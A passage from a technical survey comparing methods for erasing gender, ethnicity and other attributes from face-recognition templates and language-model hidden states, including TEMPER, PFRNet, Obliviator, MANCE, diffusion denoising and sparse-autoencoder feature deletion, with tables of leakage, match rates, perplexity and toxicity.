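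The voice system in the second row of the previous table is also trained with noise but releases templates without it, so its true leakage could be well above what the AUROC of 55% suggests. Öztürk and colleagues moved the removal term to the noise-free template in the final version of TEMPER.

### PFRNet: one code for identity, one for gender

In 2020, Bortolato and colleagues proposed PFRNet, an autoencoder for face vectors. One of its two encoders produces an identity code of 496 numbers, which becomes the template, and the other produces an attribute code of 16 numbers. The decoder rebuilds the original vector from both codes, so gender can go into the attribute code without harming the reconstruction.

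Two further losses are meant to move gender information out of the identity code and into the attribute code. The first penalizes any difference between women and men in the average value and average squared value of each coordinate of the identity code. The second rewards such differences in the attribute code. None of the losses uses people's identities, so PFRNet relies on the reconstruction error to keep faces distinguishable.

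Öztürk and colleagues reimplemented PFRNet and trained it with different weights λ on these two losses. In the table, leakage is the accuracy of the strongest attacker.

| λ | Gender leakage | Average similarity, same person | Average similarity, different people | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 96.0% | 0.744 | 0.003 | 1.4% |
| 0 | 95.6% | 0.968 | 0.877 | 3.6% |
| 0.1 | 95.7% | 0.779 | 0.147 | 1.6% |
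| 1 | 92.9% | 0.969 | 0.881 | 3.7% |
| 3 | 53.5% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 50.2% |
| 10 | 50.0% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 50.0% |

PFRNet either left gender almost untouched or collapsed. Equal averages can stop only linear attackers, and equal average squares only constrain how much each coordinate varies. Nonlinear attackers can use combinations of coordinates, which neither condition controls. The reimplementation is probably not the only cause of the poor result, because nonlinear attackers had recovered gender from PFRNet templates in two earlier evaluations, one of which used templates from PFRNet's own developers.

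The row for λ = 0 shows a plain autoencoder. Its code retained enough information for reconstruction, but the similarities between different people rose from about 0 to 0.877, and the equal error rate more than doubled. A decoder can work with vectors that point in nearly the same direction, but a system that compares angles has trouble telling them apart.

The loss included reconstruction error at λ = 3 and λ = 10 too, but this did not prevent the collapse, possibly because the decoder could still get some information from the attribute code, which is not released. DVPF, another encoder–decoder method in the comparison, collapsed at its highest removal weight, where the average similarity was 0.995 both for photographs of the same person and for those of different people. At a lower weight, DVPF had a gender leakage of 52.1% but accepted only 8.2% of genuine comparisons.

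### The TEMPER losses

TEMPER also has two codes, but the released one comes from a linear map:

r = (Wx + b) / ‖Wx + b‖

The original vector x has 512 numbers, and the template r has k numbers, with k between 12 and 256. The map from x to r is initialized with PCA, so even before training, the template contains the leading principal components and can be used to verify people's identities reasonably well.

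A nonlinear encoder produces the second code, which has 32 numbers and is meant for the attribute. The decoder rebuilds x from noisy versions of both codes. The loss combines four kinds of terms:

L = L_rec + 100·L_rel + λ·L_ent + information penalties

- **L_rec** is the reconstruction error, 1 − x·x̂.
- **L_rel**, the similarity term, is the average of (r·r′ − x·x′)² over pairs of photographs of the same person. It keeps the similarity of the two templates close to that of the original vectors.
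- **L_ent** is minus the entropy of a gender or ethnicity classifier's predictions from r, so the encoder learns to leave the classifier undecided.
- **The information penalties** keep the noisy first code close to a standard normal distribution and the second code close to a learned centre for each gender or ethnic group.

The classifier also trains on templates stored from earlier steps. This is meant to stop the encoder from repeatedly moving the attribute to a direction the current classifier no longer uses.

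The similarity term penalizes collapse much more heavily than the reconstruction error does. Suppose two photographs of one person have a similarity of 0.7. If all templates became identical, their similarity would be 1, the term would be (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09, and its weighted value would be 9. The reconstruction error would be only about 1, since a decoder that always returns the same vector has an average similarity of nearly 0 to the originals. However, the similarity term requires identity labels, which PFRNet does not need.

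The second code carried the attribute and little else, as intended. In the 42-number gender models, attackers predicted gender from it with more than 95% accuracy, but when Öztürk and colleagues used it as a template, the system accepted only 2% to 3% of genuine comparisons. They calculate that it contained at most 0.72 nats (1.04 bits) of information about the face vector, barely more than the one bit needed to record gender. The second code therefore gives the decoder about as much information as the attribute label gives an ordinary conditional decoder.

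### Comparing methods at equal leakage

Öztürk and colleagues trained TEMPER and the other learned methods on 3.1 million photographs of 8,631 people and tested them on other people. They measured leakage with four kinds of attackers: a neural network, a linear model, a nearest-neighbour classifier and a support vector machine. Each result is a balanced accuracy, the average of each group's accuracy, so chance is 50% for gender and 25% for ethnicity. Ethnicity is one of four labels (African, Asian, Caucasian or Indian), which the researchers themselves assigned in two of the data sets.

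The next table gives the highest true match rate that each method reached within each limit on leakage. A dash means that no setting of the method stayed within the limit. Untreated vectors have a true match rate of 97.6%, with a leakage of 96.0% for gender and 90.0% for ethnicity. Multi-IVE uses attribute labels to choose which principal components to remove. PE-MIU stores blocks of the vector in random order and realigns them for each comparison. FaRM trains a network to spread out the vectors within each gender or ethnic group.

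| Method | Gender leakage at most 52.5% | Gender leakage at most 60% | Ethnicity leakage at most 27.5% | Ethnicity leakage at most 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA only | 5.1% | 82.3% | 37.3% | 82.2% |
| PFRNet | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Multi-IVE | 15.7% | 68.8% | 20.8% | 80.8% |
| PE-MIU | 64.7% | 87.9% | – | 94.6% |
| FaRM | 76.7% | 80.0% | – | 79.9% |
| TEMPER | 82.4% | 94.2% | 79.6% | 95.0% |

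TEMPER was best at every limit. For gender, its lead over the next best method in the table was about 6 points at both limits. For ethnicity, the lead was 42.3 points near chance but only 0.4 points at the 40% limit. Recognition still became considerably worse. With gender leakage at 52.5% or less, the system rejected 17.6% of genuine comparisons, compared with 2.4% before treatment. At a stricter threshold that accepts only one impostor comparison in 10,000, TEMPER's true match rate was 71.0%, compared with 96.3% for untreated vectors.

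LEACE is missing from the table because it never got below any of these limits. It reduced the linear attacker's accuracy on gender from 65.1% to 48.0%, but the neural network's accuracy was 95.8% before and 96.0% after. Linear guardedness helps little here because a linear attacker could not extract most of the gender information in these vectors even before LEACE was applied.

When Öztürk and colleagues resampled the test subjects, TEMPER's lead over the earlier methods was statistically clear at every limit. Repeating four of the training runs with other random seeds changed the true match rate by at most 0.4 points. But the researchers chose the best settings on the test data, which favours methods with more settings to choose from, and for gender TEMPER had 35 settings while FaRM had 15.

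The results also depend on exactly where the limit lies. A 42-number version of TEMPER had a true match rate of 88.2% and a gender leakage that rounds to 52.5%. It does not count towards the first column, presumably because its leakage before rounding is just above the limit.

PE-MIU only rearranges the information, so its results need a separate caution. For blocks of 32 numbers or more, an attacker who had a statistical model of untreated vectors could work out the original order, which brought leakage within 11 points of the level for untreated vectors.

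### How much comes from using fewer numbers

PCA uses no attribute labels, but it did better than most of the methods designed for removal. At each limit on gender leakage above 52.5%, it had a higher true match rate than at least seven of the ten earlier methods. Keeping 42 of 512 components gave a true match rate of 92.0% and gender leakage of 70.7%, while keeping 128 gave 97.0% and 93.4%. Keeping randomly chosen coordinates instead lowered the true match rate by at most 6 points, so the number of coordinates matters more than which ones are kept.

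Plain PCA with 42 components had lower gender leakage and a higher true match rate than Multi-IVE, which uses labels to choose components. Multi-IVE kept 128 components, which reduced gender leakage to 75.2% with a true match rate of 90.2%.

With 22 numbers each, PCA had a true match rate of 82.3% and a gender leakage of 58.4%, while TEMPER had a true match rate of 82.4% and a leakage of 52.2%. TEMPER's training therefore removed most of the remaining leakage without making verification worse. PCA alone accounts for 86% of the total reduction from 96.0% to 52.2%.

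With 42-number templates and the same removal weight, training accounts for a larger share of the reduction, 39%. But it fails on long templates of 256 numbers, where gender leakage stayed at 95.5% or higher at every weight tested.

### Attackers trained on the test data

All the attackers so far were trained on one collection of photographs and tested on another. A real attacker might have labelled templates from the same source as the target. To simulate this, Öztürk and colleagues split each test set into halves with no people in common, trained attackers on one half and tested them on the other.

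Gender leakage changed little. Against these attackers, it was 51.7% for the 22-number version of TEMPER. For a 42-number version, it rose from 51.7% to 53.6%, slightly above the near-chance limit.

The ethnicity results were much worse. No tested version of TEMPER stayed below 27.5%, and the two best leaked 28.7% and 30.0%. The version with the highest true match rate in the last column of the comparison table went from 36.2% to 53.4%. PE-MIU with 16-number blocks leaked only 31.0% against the same attackers, so it would rank first at that limit, but this test did not include the attackers that exploit PE-MIU's shuffling.

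These attackers learned from fewer than 20,000 templates, compared with 3.1 million in the main test. A small amount of well-matched data was therefore more useful for inferring ethnicity than a large amount from elsewhere. Attackers have been shown to infer ethnicity at close to chance level only when they lack such well-matched data.

### What reconstruction contributed

Öztürk and colleagues also retrained the 42-number version of TEMPER without some of its parts. In the table, "autoencoder" means the decoder, the second code, the noise and the information penalties, which they always removed together. The removal weight is 30 for gender and 3 for ethnicity. Each cell gives the true match rate, then the leakage.

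| Autoencoder | Similarity term | Stored templates | Gender | Ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 81.0%, 51.7% | 88.4%, 28.6% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 81.1%, 52.6% | 87.6%, 28.8% |
| No | Yes | No | 84.0%, 52.4% | 83.9%, 27.2% |
| No | No | Yes | 49.6%, 53.2% | Not reported |
| No | No | No | 70.9%, 53.6% | 41.0%, 25.9% |
| Yes | No | No | 77.4%, 51.2% | 30.8%, 30.4% |

Removing the autoencoder alone hardly changed the true match rate for gender. Removing the similarity term as well lowered the rate by 31.4 points, from 81.0% to 49.6%, so the loss comes from removing the similarity term. The size of the loss also depends on the stored templates, because when those were removed too, the rate was only 10.1 points below that of the full method.

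One informative combination is missing. Nobody tested the autoencoder with the stored templates but without the similarity term, so it is unclear whether reconstruction could have prevented part of the 31.4-point loss. The last two rows give mixed evidence. Without the similarity term and the stored templates, the autoencoder raised the true match rate for gender by 6.5 points and lowered leakage by 2.4 points. For ethnicity, it lowered the true match rate by 10.2 points and raised leakage by 4.5. (The last row also lacks the linear half of the training classifier, which may account for some of these differences.)

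In the full method, the autoencoder gives a small but repeatable benefit. Across three random seeds, gender leakage was between 51.7% and 52.0% with the autoencoder and between 52.3% and 52.7% without it. For ethnicity, the autoencoder raised the true match rate by just under one percentage point.

The similarity term probably helps more than the reconstruction error because it preserves the similarity between two photographs of one person, which verification uses. The reconstruction error covers everything in the vector, including details of a particular photograph that don't help to identify anyone.

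Experiments with different starting points show the limits of reconstruction more directly. The next table gives true match rates for gender models with the autoencoder but without the similarity term or the stored templates.

| Removal weight λ | Starting from PCA | Starting from random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.2% | 93.2% |
| 3 | 77.1% | 50.2% |
| 30 | 77.4% | 1.7% |

Without a removal term, the autoencoder learned an equally good template from either starting point, slightly better than plain PCA's 92.0%. Reconstruction alone is therefore enough to learn a template that works for verification, but it could not preserve that template when the removal term was strong. At λ = 30, making the classifier completely undecided can lower the loss by up to 30 × 0.69 = 21, while the worst plausible reconstruction error adds about 1.

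Starting from PCA made up for much of this weakness. PCA gives the best linear reconstruction for a given number of components, so TEMPER begins with most of what a linear encoder could learn from a reconstruction loss. This helps to explain why removing the explicit loss made so little difference. The starting point also affected how well gender could be removed. With the similarity term and stored templates restored and λ = 30, a random start gave a true match rate of 81.9%, about the same as the PCA start, but gender leakage was 65.8% instead of 51.7%.

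## Erasing and changing attributes in the hidden states of language models

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps a vector for each. Every layer updates these vectors, called hidden states. After the final layer, the model turns the last token's hidden state into a probability for each possible next token.

Some users take hidden states out of the model and give them to a separate classifier, such as one that sorts biographies by profession. They can retrain the classifier, so an edited state only has to keep the right information. Others edit a state while the model is running and let the remaining layers continue from it. They do not retrain those layers, so the edited state must have the same number of coordinates with the same meanings, and should resemble the states the layers normally receive.

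Edits easily break the last condition. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that, under certain assumptions, adding a typical steering vector to a model's state almost surely gives a state that no prompt could produce. Prompts are countable and states form a continuum, so a shifted state has essentially no chance of exactly matching one produced by a prompt. The theorem only covers exact matches, though. A state very close to a natural one may still work perfectly well, so in practice the distance and direction of the edit matter.

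### Obliviator: preserving information without a decoder

Obliviator is the closest competitor to the conditional autoencoder. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, use HSIC, the kernel measure of dependence, both to remove the attribute and to preserve everything else. The method works in rounds, each with two steps:

1. Train an encoder to lower the HSIC between the code and the attribute, and to raise the HSIC between the code and the original vector, the vector from the previous round and, if available, the task label.
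2. Find functions of the code that correlate strongly with the things to be kept but have zero covariance with the attribute. Their values become the input to the next round.

In the first step, HSIC adds up many separate patterns of dependence into one number, so an encoder can discard a weak pattern with little penalty, even if the task depends on it. The second step compensates by making such patterns easier for the next encoder to detect.

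In tests on BERT, Obliviator reduced the accuracy of nonlinear attackers to chance on all three data sets, while the best earlier method left it 8 to 14 points above chance. Task labels helped considerably, especially on two sets of tweets with yes-or-no tasks. With states from DeepSeek-LLM-7B and profession labels, removing gender from biographies only slightly reduced accuracy in predicting professions. Akbari and colleagues take this as a strong sign that the trade-off reflects what a particular model has learned and not necessarily a link in the real world. A better model can reduce the loss of accuracy, but not below the limit set by the correlation between gender and profession.

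### The conditional autoencoder on four language models

Simai and colleagues tested their conditional autoencoder on the same data. Bias in Bios contains short biographies from 28 professions, 53.7% of them about men. The task in DIAL-SENTIMENT is to tell happy tweets from sad ones, and in DIAL-MENTION it is to predict whether a tweet mentions another user. The attribute in both DIAL data sets is the author's race, inferred from dialect.

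The hidden states come from BERT, GPT-2, DeepSeek-LLM-7B and LLaMA-3.2-1B and have between 768 and 4,096 dimensions. For BERT, each text's vector is the hidden state of a special token at the start, and for the other models it is the average of the hidden states of all tokens. The encoder reduces this vector to 512 dimensions. Training uses attribute labels but no task labels.

The main attacker was a network with five hidden layers. Simai and colleagues trained it three times on each set of codes and took the highest accuracy as the measure of leakage. They also trained every autoencoder with five random seeds and reported the one with the best trade-off. They did the same for the competing methods, so the comparison is fair in this respect, but the figures describe good runs rather than typical ones.

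The next table compares the methods at similar leakage on the biographies. The Obliviator column covers its versions with and without profession labels.

| Model | Attacker's accuracy on gender | Profession, untreated | Profession, conditional autoencoder | Profession, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | about 56% | 80.5% | about 74% | 56% without labels, 61% with |
| GPT-2 | about 58% | Not reported | about 70% | 56% to 65% |
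| DeepSeek | about 57% | 84.8% | 76.3% | 50% to 70% |
| LLaMA | about 63% | 83.4% | about 81% | 66% to 74% |

On BERT, the autoencoder beats the version of Obliviator that uses profession labels by 13 points and the version that doesn't by 18. Other methods, including INLP and FaRM, either leak more gender information or lose more profession information. On GPT-2, the autoencoder's lead over the best Obliviator result shrinks to about 5 points. On LLaMA, profession accuracy is high, but gender is still partly recoverable, since an attacker predicts it with accuracy 9 points above the 53.7% achieved by always guessing "man".

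The tweets gave a more mixed result. On DIAL-SENTIMENT, the autoencoder beat both versions of Obliviator at low leakage, but on DIAL-MENTION it only matched the version with task labels. (Matching it without using those labels is still an achievement.)

Three further kinds of attackers checked the BERT codes. Each cell gives accuracy on the attribute, then on the task.

| Attacker | Biographies | DIAL-MENTION | DIAL-SENTIMENT |
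|---|---|---|---|
| Network with four layers | 55.6%, 73.3% | 52.9%, 69.1% | 64.1%, 67.2% |
| Support vector machine | 54.3%, 75.4% | 56.0%, 70.7% | 63.8%, 65.4% |
| Nearest neighbours | 56.8%, 74.8% | 57.3%, 70.3% | 62.4%, 62.1% |
| Always guessing the larger group | 53.7%, – | 50.1%, – | 63.1%, – |

On DIAL-MENTION, the nearest-neighbour attacker beat guessing by 7.2 points, while the network attacker beat guessing by only 2.8. The main comparison on that data set used a network attacker, so it may understate leakage.

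Simai and colleagues also tested directly whether the tweets' codes were independent of race, using 20 separate samples of each size. If the codes were independent, about one test in 20 would wrongly detect dependence. No test detected dependence with 1,000 tweets per sample, but with 5,000, 13 of 20 tests did on DIAL-MENTION and 10 of 20 on DIAL-SENTIMENT. In untreated BERT states, every test detected dependence with 1,000 tweets. The codes therefore still contain some information about race, but detecting it takes much more data.

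This is also the most direct comparison so far between reconstruction and another way of preserving information. Both methods remove the attribute by lowering HSIC, and they differ mainly in how they keep the rest. Reconstruction did better, but part of the gap could come from the training procedure, because Obliviator trains a new encoder in each of up to 15 rounds and nobody has tested it with a reconstruction term in place of its HSIC terms. The autoencoder also trains faster, taking about 9 minutes for the BERT biographies compared with an estimated 25 for 15 rounds of Obliviator without labels.

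Obliviator's output may not fit back into the language model, because its number of coordinates depends on how many functions the second step selects. The 512-number code doesn't fit either, but the conditional decoder can turn it back into a full hidden state.

### Changing an attribute with the same decoder

The user can change an attribute without further training by encoding a state h and decoding it with a different value c′. For example, d(e(h), male) turns the state for a woman's biography into an estimate of the state the language model would have produced if the same biography were about a man.

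Simai and colleagues first tested converted states with gender and profession classifiers trained on the original states. The gender classifier classified 99.9% of the BERT states converted from female to male as male. Profession accuracy was 78.2%, compared with 80.1% for a retrained classifier on states passed through the autoencoder with gender unchanged.

However, mean matching, which shifts each state by the difference between the groups' averages, also converted more than 99.9% of the states and kept the same profession accuracy to within 0.02 points. On DeepSeek and LLaMA, it kept about half a point more accuracy than the autoencoder. The autoencoder's only consistent advantage in this test was a slightly smaller gap between women and men in how often the classifier recognized their professions.

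The methods differed more when new attackers tried to recover the original gender from converted states of Llama-2-7B. The attackers were right 63.3% of the time after conversion with the autoencoder, 78.1% for untouched states and 93.8% after mean matching. Mean matching probably increased their accuracy because the direction of its shift depends on the person's true gender. The autoencoder's conversion lowered profession accuracy from 56.2% to 49.5%, while mean matching left it unchanged.

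MUtE, Saillenfest's method with a separate invertible map for each group, can also change an attribute. It applies the map for the state's own group, then the inverse of another group's map, which avoids reconstruction error.

### Adding only the difference between two decodings

Replacing a state once is fairly safe, but generating text requires an edit at every token, and reconstruction error then makes the text unusable. When Simai and colleagues replaced the final state of Qwen2.5-7B with a decoded version at every token, the text's perplexity rose from 3.44 to 2,807. Perplexity is higher when the unedited model assigns the text a lower probability. An autoencoder with 2,048 numbers in its code, trained on more token positions, lowered perplexity to 10.9, which is still high.

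Their solution is to keep the original state and add only the change that the decoder predicts:

h′ = h + β[d(e(h), c′) − d(e(h), c)]

Here c is the old value, c′ is the new one and β sets the strength. To see why this helps, write the original state as h = d(e(h), c) + r, where r is the reconstruction error. With β = 1, the formula becomes

h′ = d(e(h), c′) + r

Changing an attribute by adding the difference between two decoder outputs to the hidden state h keeps whatever the decoder failed to rebuild. Suppose h is (0.8, 0.30), with gender in the first coordinate, and the decoder returns (0.8, 0.20) for "female" and (−0.8, 0.20) for "male". Replacing h with the "male" output gives (−0.8, 0.20) and loses a third of the second coordinate. Adding the "male" output minus the "female" output to h gives (−0.8, 0.30), which changes only the gender coordinate.

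Keeping r also keeps any traces of the attribute in it, and the theorems about erasure apply to the code but not to h′. In a test on toxicity, a classifier trained on original states classified 92.9% of fully replaced toxic states as non-toxic, but only 71.3% of states edited with β = 1. With β = 2, it classified 97.1% as non-toxic, but accuracy in predicting the topic fell from 52.0% to 39.6%.

### Making generated text less toxic

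For their main test of generation, Simai and colleagues trained the autoencoder on Qwen's states for toxic and non-toxic prompts. They edited every state from "toxic" to "non-toxic" while the model continued 1,000 new prompts by 20 tokens each. They edited only the final layer because later layers partly undo edits to earlier layers by drawing on the unedited states of other tokens.

A separate classifier scored the toxicity of each continuation. Topicality is how similar a continuation is to its prompt. Since stronger edits lower both toxicity and topicality, the table groups settings with similar topicality. Activation addition adds a fixed vector to each state, and MiMiC matches the averages and covariances of the two groups.

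| Method | Toxicity | Perplexity | Topicality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 0.163 | 3.44 | 0.387 |
| Mean matching | 0.095 | 3.74 | 0.358 |
| Activation addition | 0.076 | 4.03 | 0.335 |
| MiMiC | 0.078 | 3.94 | 0.351 |
| Autoencoder, β = 1 | 0.074 | 3.81 | 0.352 |
| Activation addition, stronger | 0.047 | 4.98 | 0.301 |
| MiMiC, stronger | 0.034 | 5.28 | 0.302 |
| Autoencoder, β = 2 | 0.037 | 4.77 | 0.303 |
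| Activation addition, strongest | 0.029 | 6.60 | 0.264 |
| MiMiC, strongest | 0.018 | 7.66 | 0.266 |
| Autoencoder, β = 3 | 0.018 | 6.86 | 0.263 |

With β = 1, the autoencoder more than halves toxicity and raises perplexity by about a tenth. Cutting toxicity by almost 90% doubles perplexity and takes the text further off topic. The autoencoder's lead over simpler methods is small. Its perplexity is lower than MiMiC's at each level, but their toxicity scores at the first level are too close to rank with confidence. Generation is also sensitive to tiny numerical differences. Switching to another type of GPU changed 232 of 1,000 continuations of the unedited model. All rows of the table come from one run on one GPU, which avoids this problem but doesn't show how much the results vary.

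The effect of adding the difference was clearer for gender. On Llama-2-7B, replacing the state at every token raised perplexity from 2.28 to 8.97, while adding the difference with β = 1 raised it only to 2.46. Neither method left any words of the original gender in the generated text. Activation addition had slightly lower perplexity (2.36) but left three such words.

Removing toxicity from the states themselves was less successful. New attackers recognized it with 77.1% accuracy in replaced Qwen states and 86.8% in untouched ones, against a chance level of 50%. MiMiC reduced their accuracy further, to 71.3%, but its formula is invertible, so an attacker who knew it could undo the edit and reach 84.9%. The autoencoder compresses the state to 512 numbers, so its edit has no inverse. The topic alone predicts toxicity with 71.4% accuracy, so no method could reduce attackers' accuracy much below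 that without also removing information about the topic.

### MANCE: moving only where natural states vary

Reconstruction error penalizes lost information, but it doesn't directly require an edited state to look natural. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) adds this requirement without training a decoder. It assumes that natural states lie near a curved surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the full space, and that edits along this surface damage other information less.

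The method trains a nonlinear classifier to predict the attribute, then repeats three steps for each state:

1. Find the state's nearest neighbours among the natural, unedited states, and run PCA on them. The leading components show the directions in which natural states vary nearby.
2. Calculate the gradient, the direction in which the classifier's prediction changes fastest. Keep only the part that lies along those components, and give more weight to components with more variation.
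3. Subtract the state's component along the resulting direction, but move no further than a set fraction of the average distance to the neighbours.

For example, suppose natural states near a given point vary in the first two coordinates and hardly at all in the third. If the gradient is (0.6, 0, 0.8), an ordinary method would change the third coordinate most. MANCE reduces the gradient to (0.6, 0, 0), so it moves only along the first coordinate. Every eight rounds, it trains a new classifier on the edited states, because removing the most obvious traces can expose others.

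MANCE+ applies LEACE first. MANCE++ also removes two directions in which the groups differ most in their variation.

Avitan and colleagues tested these methods on 13 language models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. The attributes to remove were gender, safety and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each, they measured how much accuracy fell on a second property that should survive, such as profession. In the table, "leakage" is how many points an attacker scored above the majority guess, averaged over the settings where the method stayed within the allowed loss. "At chance" is the number of those settings in which the attacker scored within half a point of the majority guess.

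| Method | Leakage, loss of at most 1 point | At chance | Leakage, loss of at most 5 points | At chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 | 5 of 38 | 18.6 | 5 of 39 |
| INLP | 14.1 | 7 of 38 | 13.7 | 8 of 39 |
| Obliviator | 4.3 | 13 of 39 | 4.0 | 13 of 39 |
| MANCE | 5.3 | 13 of 35 | 1.8 | 24 of 39 |
| MANCE+ | 1.4 | 23 of 38 | 0.7 | 29 of 39 |
| MANCE++ | 1.6 | 19 of 33 | 0.0 | 34 of 38 |
| MANCE++ without the manifold | 5.7 | 7 of 20 | 10.0 | 11 of 32 |

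MANCE++'s advantage over Obliviator was greatest for gender, which is strongly correlated with profession. MANCE++ reduced gender prediction to chance on 12 of 13 models with a loss of at most 5 points, while Obliviator did so on none. Results were similar for image vectors from CLIP, a model that places pictures and captions in the same space. When the properties to keep were those most correlated with the erased attribute, MANCE++ lost at most 3 points for 34 of 40 facial attributes, and Obliviator did so for 15.

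The last row of the table is meant to isolate the effect of the manifold. However, that version also uses one fixed step size for all states instead of the limit based on neighbours, so the comparison doesn't show which of the two changes caused the damage.

The near-zero leakage figures also call for some caution, because for each method that works in rounds, Avitan and colleagues picked the round with leakage closest to chance using the same test data they reported results on. With 2,400 test examples, accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about one point, so choosing among many rounds will often produce a figure near zero by luck. Their attacker had two layers, fewer than the main attacker Simai and colleagues used. The two methods have not been compared directly, so it is not known whether a decoder or a manifold estimate preserves more.

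MANCE's output has the same number of coordinates as the original state, so it can go straight back into the model. But every new state requires a neighbour search and a separate PCA in each round. The gender test took about eight minutes with MANCE and seconds with LEACE.

### Repairing an edited state by denoising

Another way to keep hidden states natural is to edit them freely and then repair them. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, trained a diffusion model for this purpose on one billion hidden states from a middle layer of Llama. The model extends the denoising autoencoder of 2008, which learned to repair a fixed amount of damage, to all noise levels from no noise to pure noise.

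Training picks a noise level t between 0 and 1 and mixes a natural state z₀ with random noise n:

z_t = (1 − t)z₀ + t·n

A network then learns to predict n − z₀, the direction from the state to the noise, by minimizing the mean squared error. If z₀ is 0.8, the noise is −0.2 and t is 0.5, the mixture is 0.3 and the target is −1.0. Subtracting half of the target from the mixture gives 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8, the original value.

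Repairing an edited state takes four steps:

1. Edit the state, for example by adding a steering vector for positive sentiment.
2. Rescale every coordinate to mean 0 and variance 1, and mix the state half and half with noise.
3. Remove the noise gradually in about 20 small steps. In each one, the network predicts the direction to the noise, and the state moves a little the other way.
4. Restore the original scale and put the state back into the language model.

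More noise gives the network more freedom to correct the state, but it also removes more of the original information.

To measure reconstruction, Luo and colleagues applied this procedure to unedited states. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model's loss on ordinary text rose by 0.051 with the diffusion model and by 0.198 with a sparse autoencoder (described below). Perplexity therefore rose by about 5% and 22%, respectively. The comparison partly reflects differences in size and purpose, because the diffusion model has more than three times as many parameters as the sparse autoencoder and doesn't have to represent states with a small set of active features.

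For sentiment, the steering vector was the difference between the average states of positive and negative texts. Strong steering often makes a model repeat itself. In one example, the steered model wrote the same sentence about being a good student three times. With denoising and an even stronger vector, it instead began to describe a story about a little girl. Across 1,000 opening phrases, denoising gave stronger positive or negative sentiment at equal fluency. Denoising helped most when the added vector was at least as long as a typical state, and it helped more when the diffusion model had been trained with more computing power.

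Denoising also improved feature steering, which adds a direction taken from a sparse autoencoder to the hidden states. Over 500 randomly chosen features, text generated with denoising matched the features' descriptions better at the same fluency, as scored by another language model.

### Can denoising bring a removed attribute back?

Luo and colleagues tested denoising on attributes they had added, not ones they had removed, so their results don't answer this question. The mathematics partly answers it.

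If an edited state is completely independent of a person's gender, a denoiser can't recover that gender from it, but it can fill in a typical value. Most nurses in the training text are women, so the repaired state of a nurse may lean female again. This would restore the stereotype the user wanted to remove, even though it wouldn't reveal the particular nurse's gender.

If an erasure method leaves traces of an attribute, denoising could amplify them. Suppose that natural states show gender as +1 or −1 in 300 coordinates, and an erasure method has shrunk this to ±0.1. After the states are mixed equally with independent noise, gender can be predicted with only 54% accuracy from any one coordinate, but with 96% accuracy from all 300 together. A good denoiser combines the coordinates and returns a natural state, in which gender is back at full strength. If the trace were in only one coordinate,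 the noise would almost erase it. It is unknown which effect is stronger in real models, so an audit has to try to recover the attribute from the states after denoising.

Experiments show that later processing can work against an edit. One example is the attention effect that led Simai and colleagues to choose the final layer. *ESSI* (2026), a study of image generators, also notes that later parts of the network and the text prompt can restore a concept that an edit has removed at one point in the network.

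### Deleting features with a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder's code has many more numbers than its input, but training keeps most of the code at zero for any given input. Researchers often find that a single number in the code, called a feature, responds to a recognizable concept. The decoder adds up one direction for each active feature to rebuild the input.

Unlike the conditional autoencoder, it learns nothing about a target attribute during training. The user removes the attribute afterwards:

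1. Encode labelled examples and find the features that differ most between the groups.
2. Set those features to zero, or reduce them.
3. Decode the remaining features.

The third step introduces reconstruction error even if the user deletes nothing, as the 22% rise in perplexity on Llama shows. The usual remedy is to calculate the error on the original state and add it back after the deletion, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) does. *ESSI* gets the same result by subtracting only what the deleted features contributed. This is the same idea as adding the difference between two decodings and has the same weakness, because any part of the attribute that is in the reconstruction error survives.

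Training a sparse autoencoder does not make the features that remain after deletion independent of the attribute. One feature may also correspond to several in an autoencoder trained from a different random start, according to *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), so a list of features to delete does not carry over reliably. Deleting ordinary coordinates can also miss much of an attribute. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) examined a method that replaces the 100 of 512 coordinates in image-text vectors most related to race, gender or age. Linear attackers lost less than 1% of their accuracy.

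Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how much deleting an attribute from CLIP's representations damages the other information in them. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on about 37 million images and tried to remove gender from the representations of celebrity photographs. In the table, bias is how far the gender balance of search results differs from that of the whole collection. Utility is the lowest AUROC for recognizing hair colour in any group, where 0.5 is chance.

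| Treatment | Bias | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.114 | 0.755 |
| Delete features and decode | 0.061 | 0.528 |
| Remove one direction, from decoder weights | 0.067 | 0.652 |
| Remove one direction, from encoder weights | 0.035 | 0.629 |
| The same, with adjusted encoder weights | 0.079 | 0.752 |

Deleting features roughly halved bias, but the vectors became almost useless for recognizing hair colour in the worst-affected group. The comparison doesn't include decoding without deletion, so it doesn't show how much of the loss came from reconstruction error. The other treatments skip the decoder and combine the selected features' weights into a single direction, then subtract each vector's component along it, much as hard debiasing does. The last version kept nearly all utility but removed less bias.

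These results also depend on how the user selects features. For the table's second row, Bărbălau and colleagues chose the features whose distributions differed most between women and men. When they chose features with a linear classifier instead, deletion increased bias to 0.260. They measured the balance of search results, not leakage, so a new attacker might still recover gender after any of these treatments.

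One study found that setting sparse autoencoder features to zero was ineffective for making a language model forget a topic, and that stronger edits to several features had side effects at least as bad as those of existing methods. Reducing features selectively may work better. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025) found that editing sparse features in Gemma-2 and DeepSeek-R1 removed a concept more selectively than editing the models' own neurons. The method that best preserved fluency reduced each feature according to how strongly its current value indicated the unwanted concept. On DeepSeek-R1, it raised perplexity less than the other methods on all but one data set.

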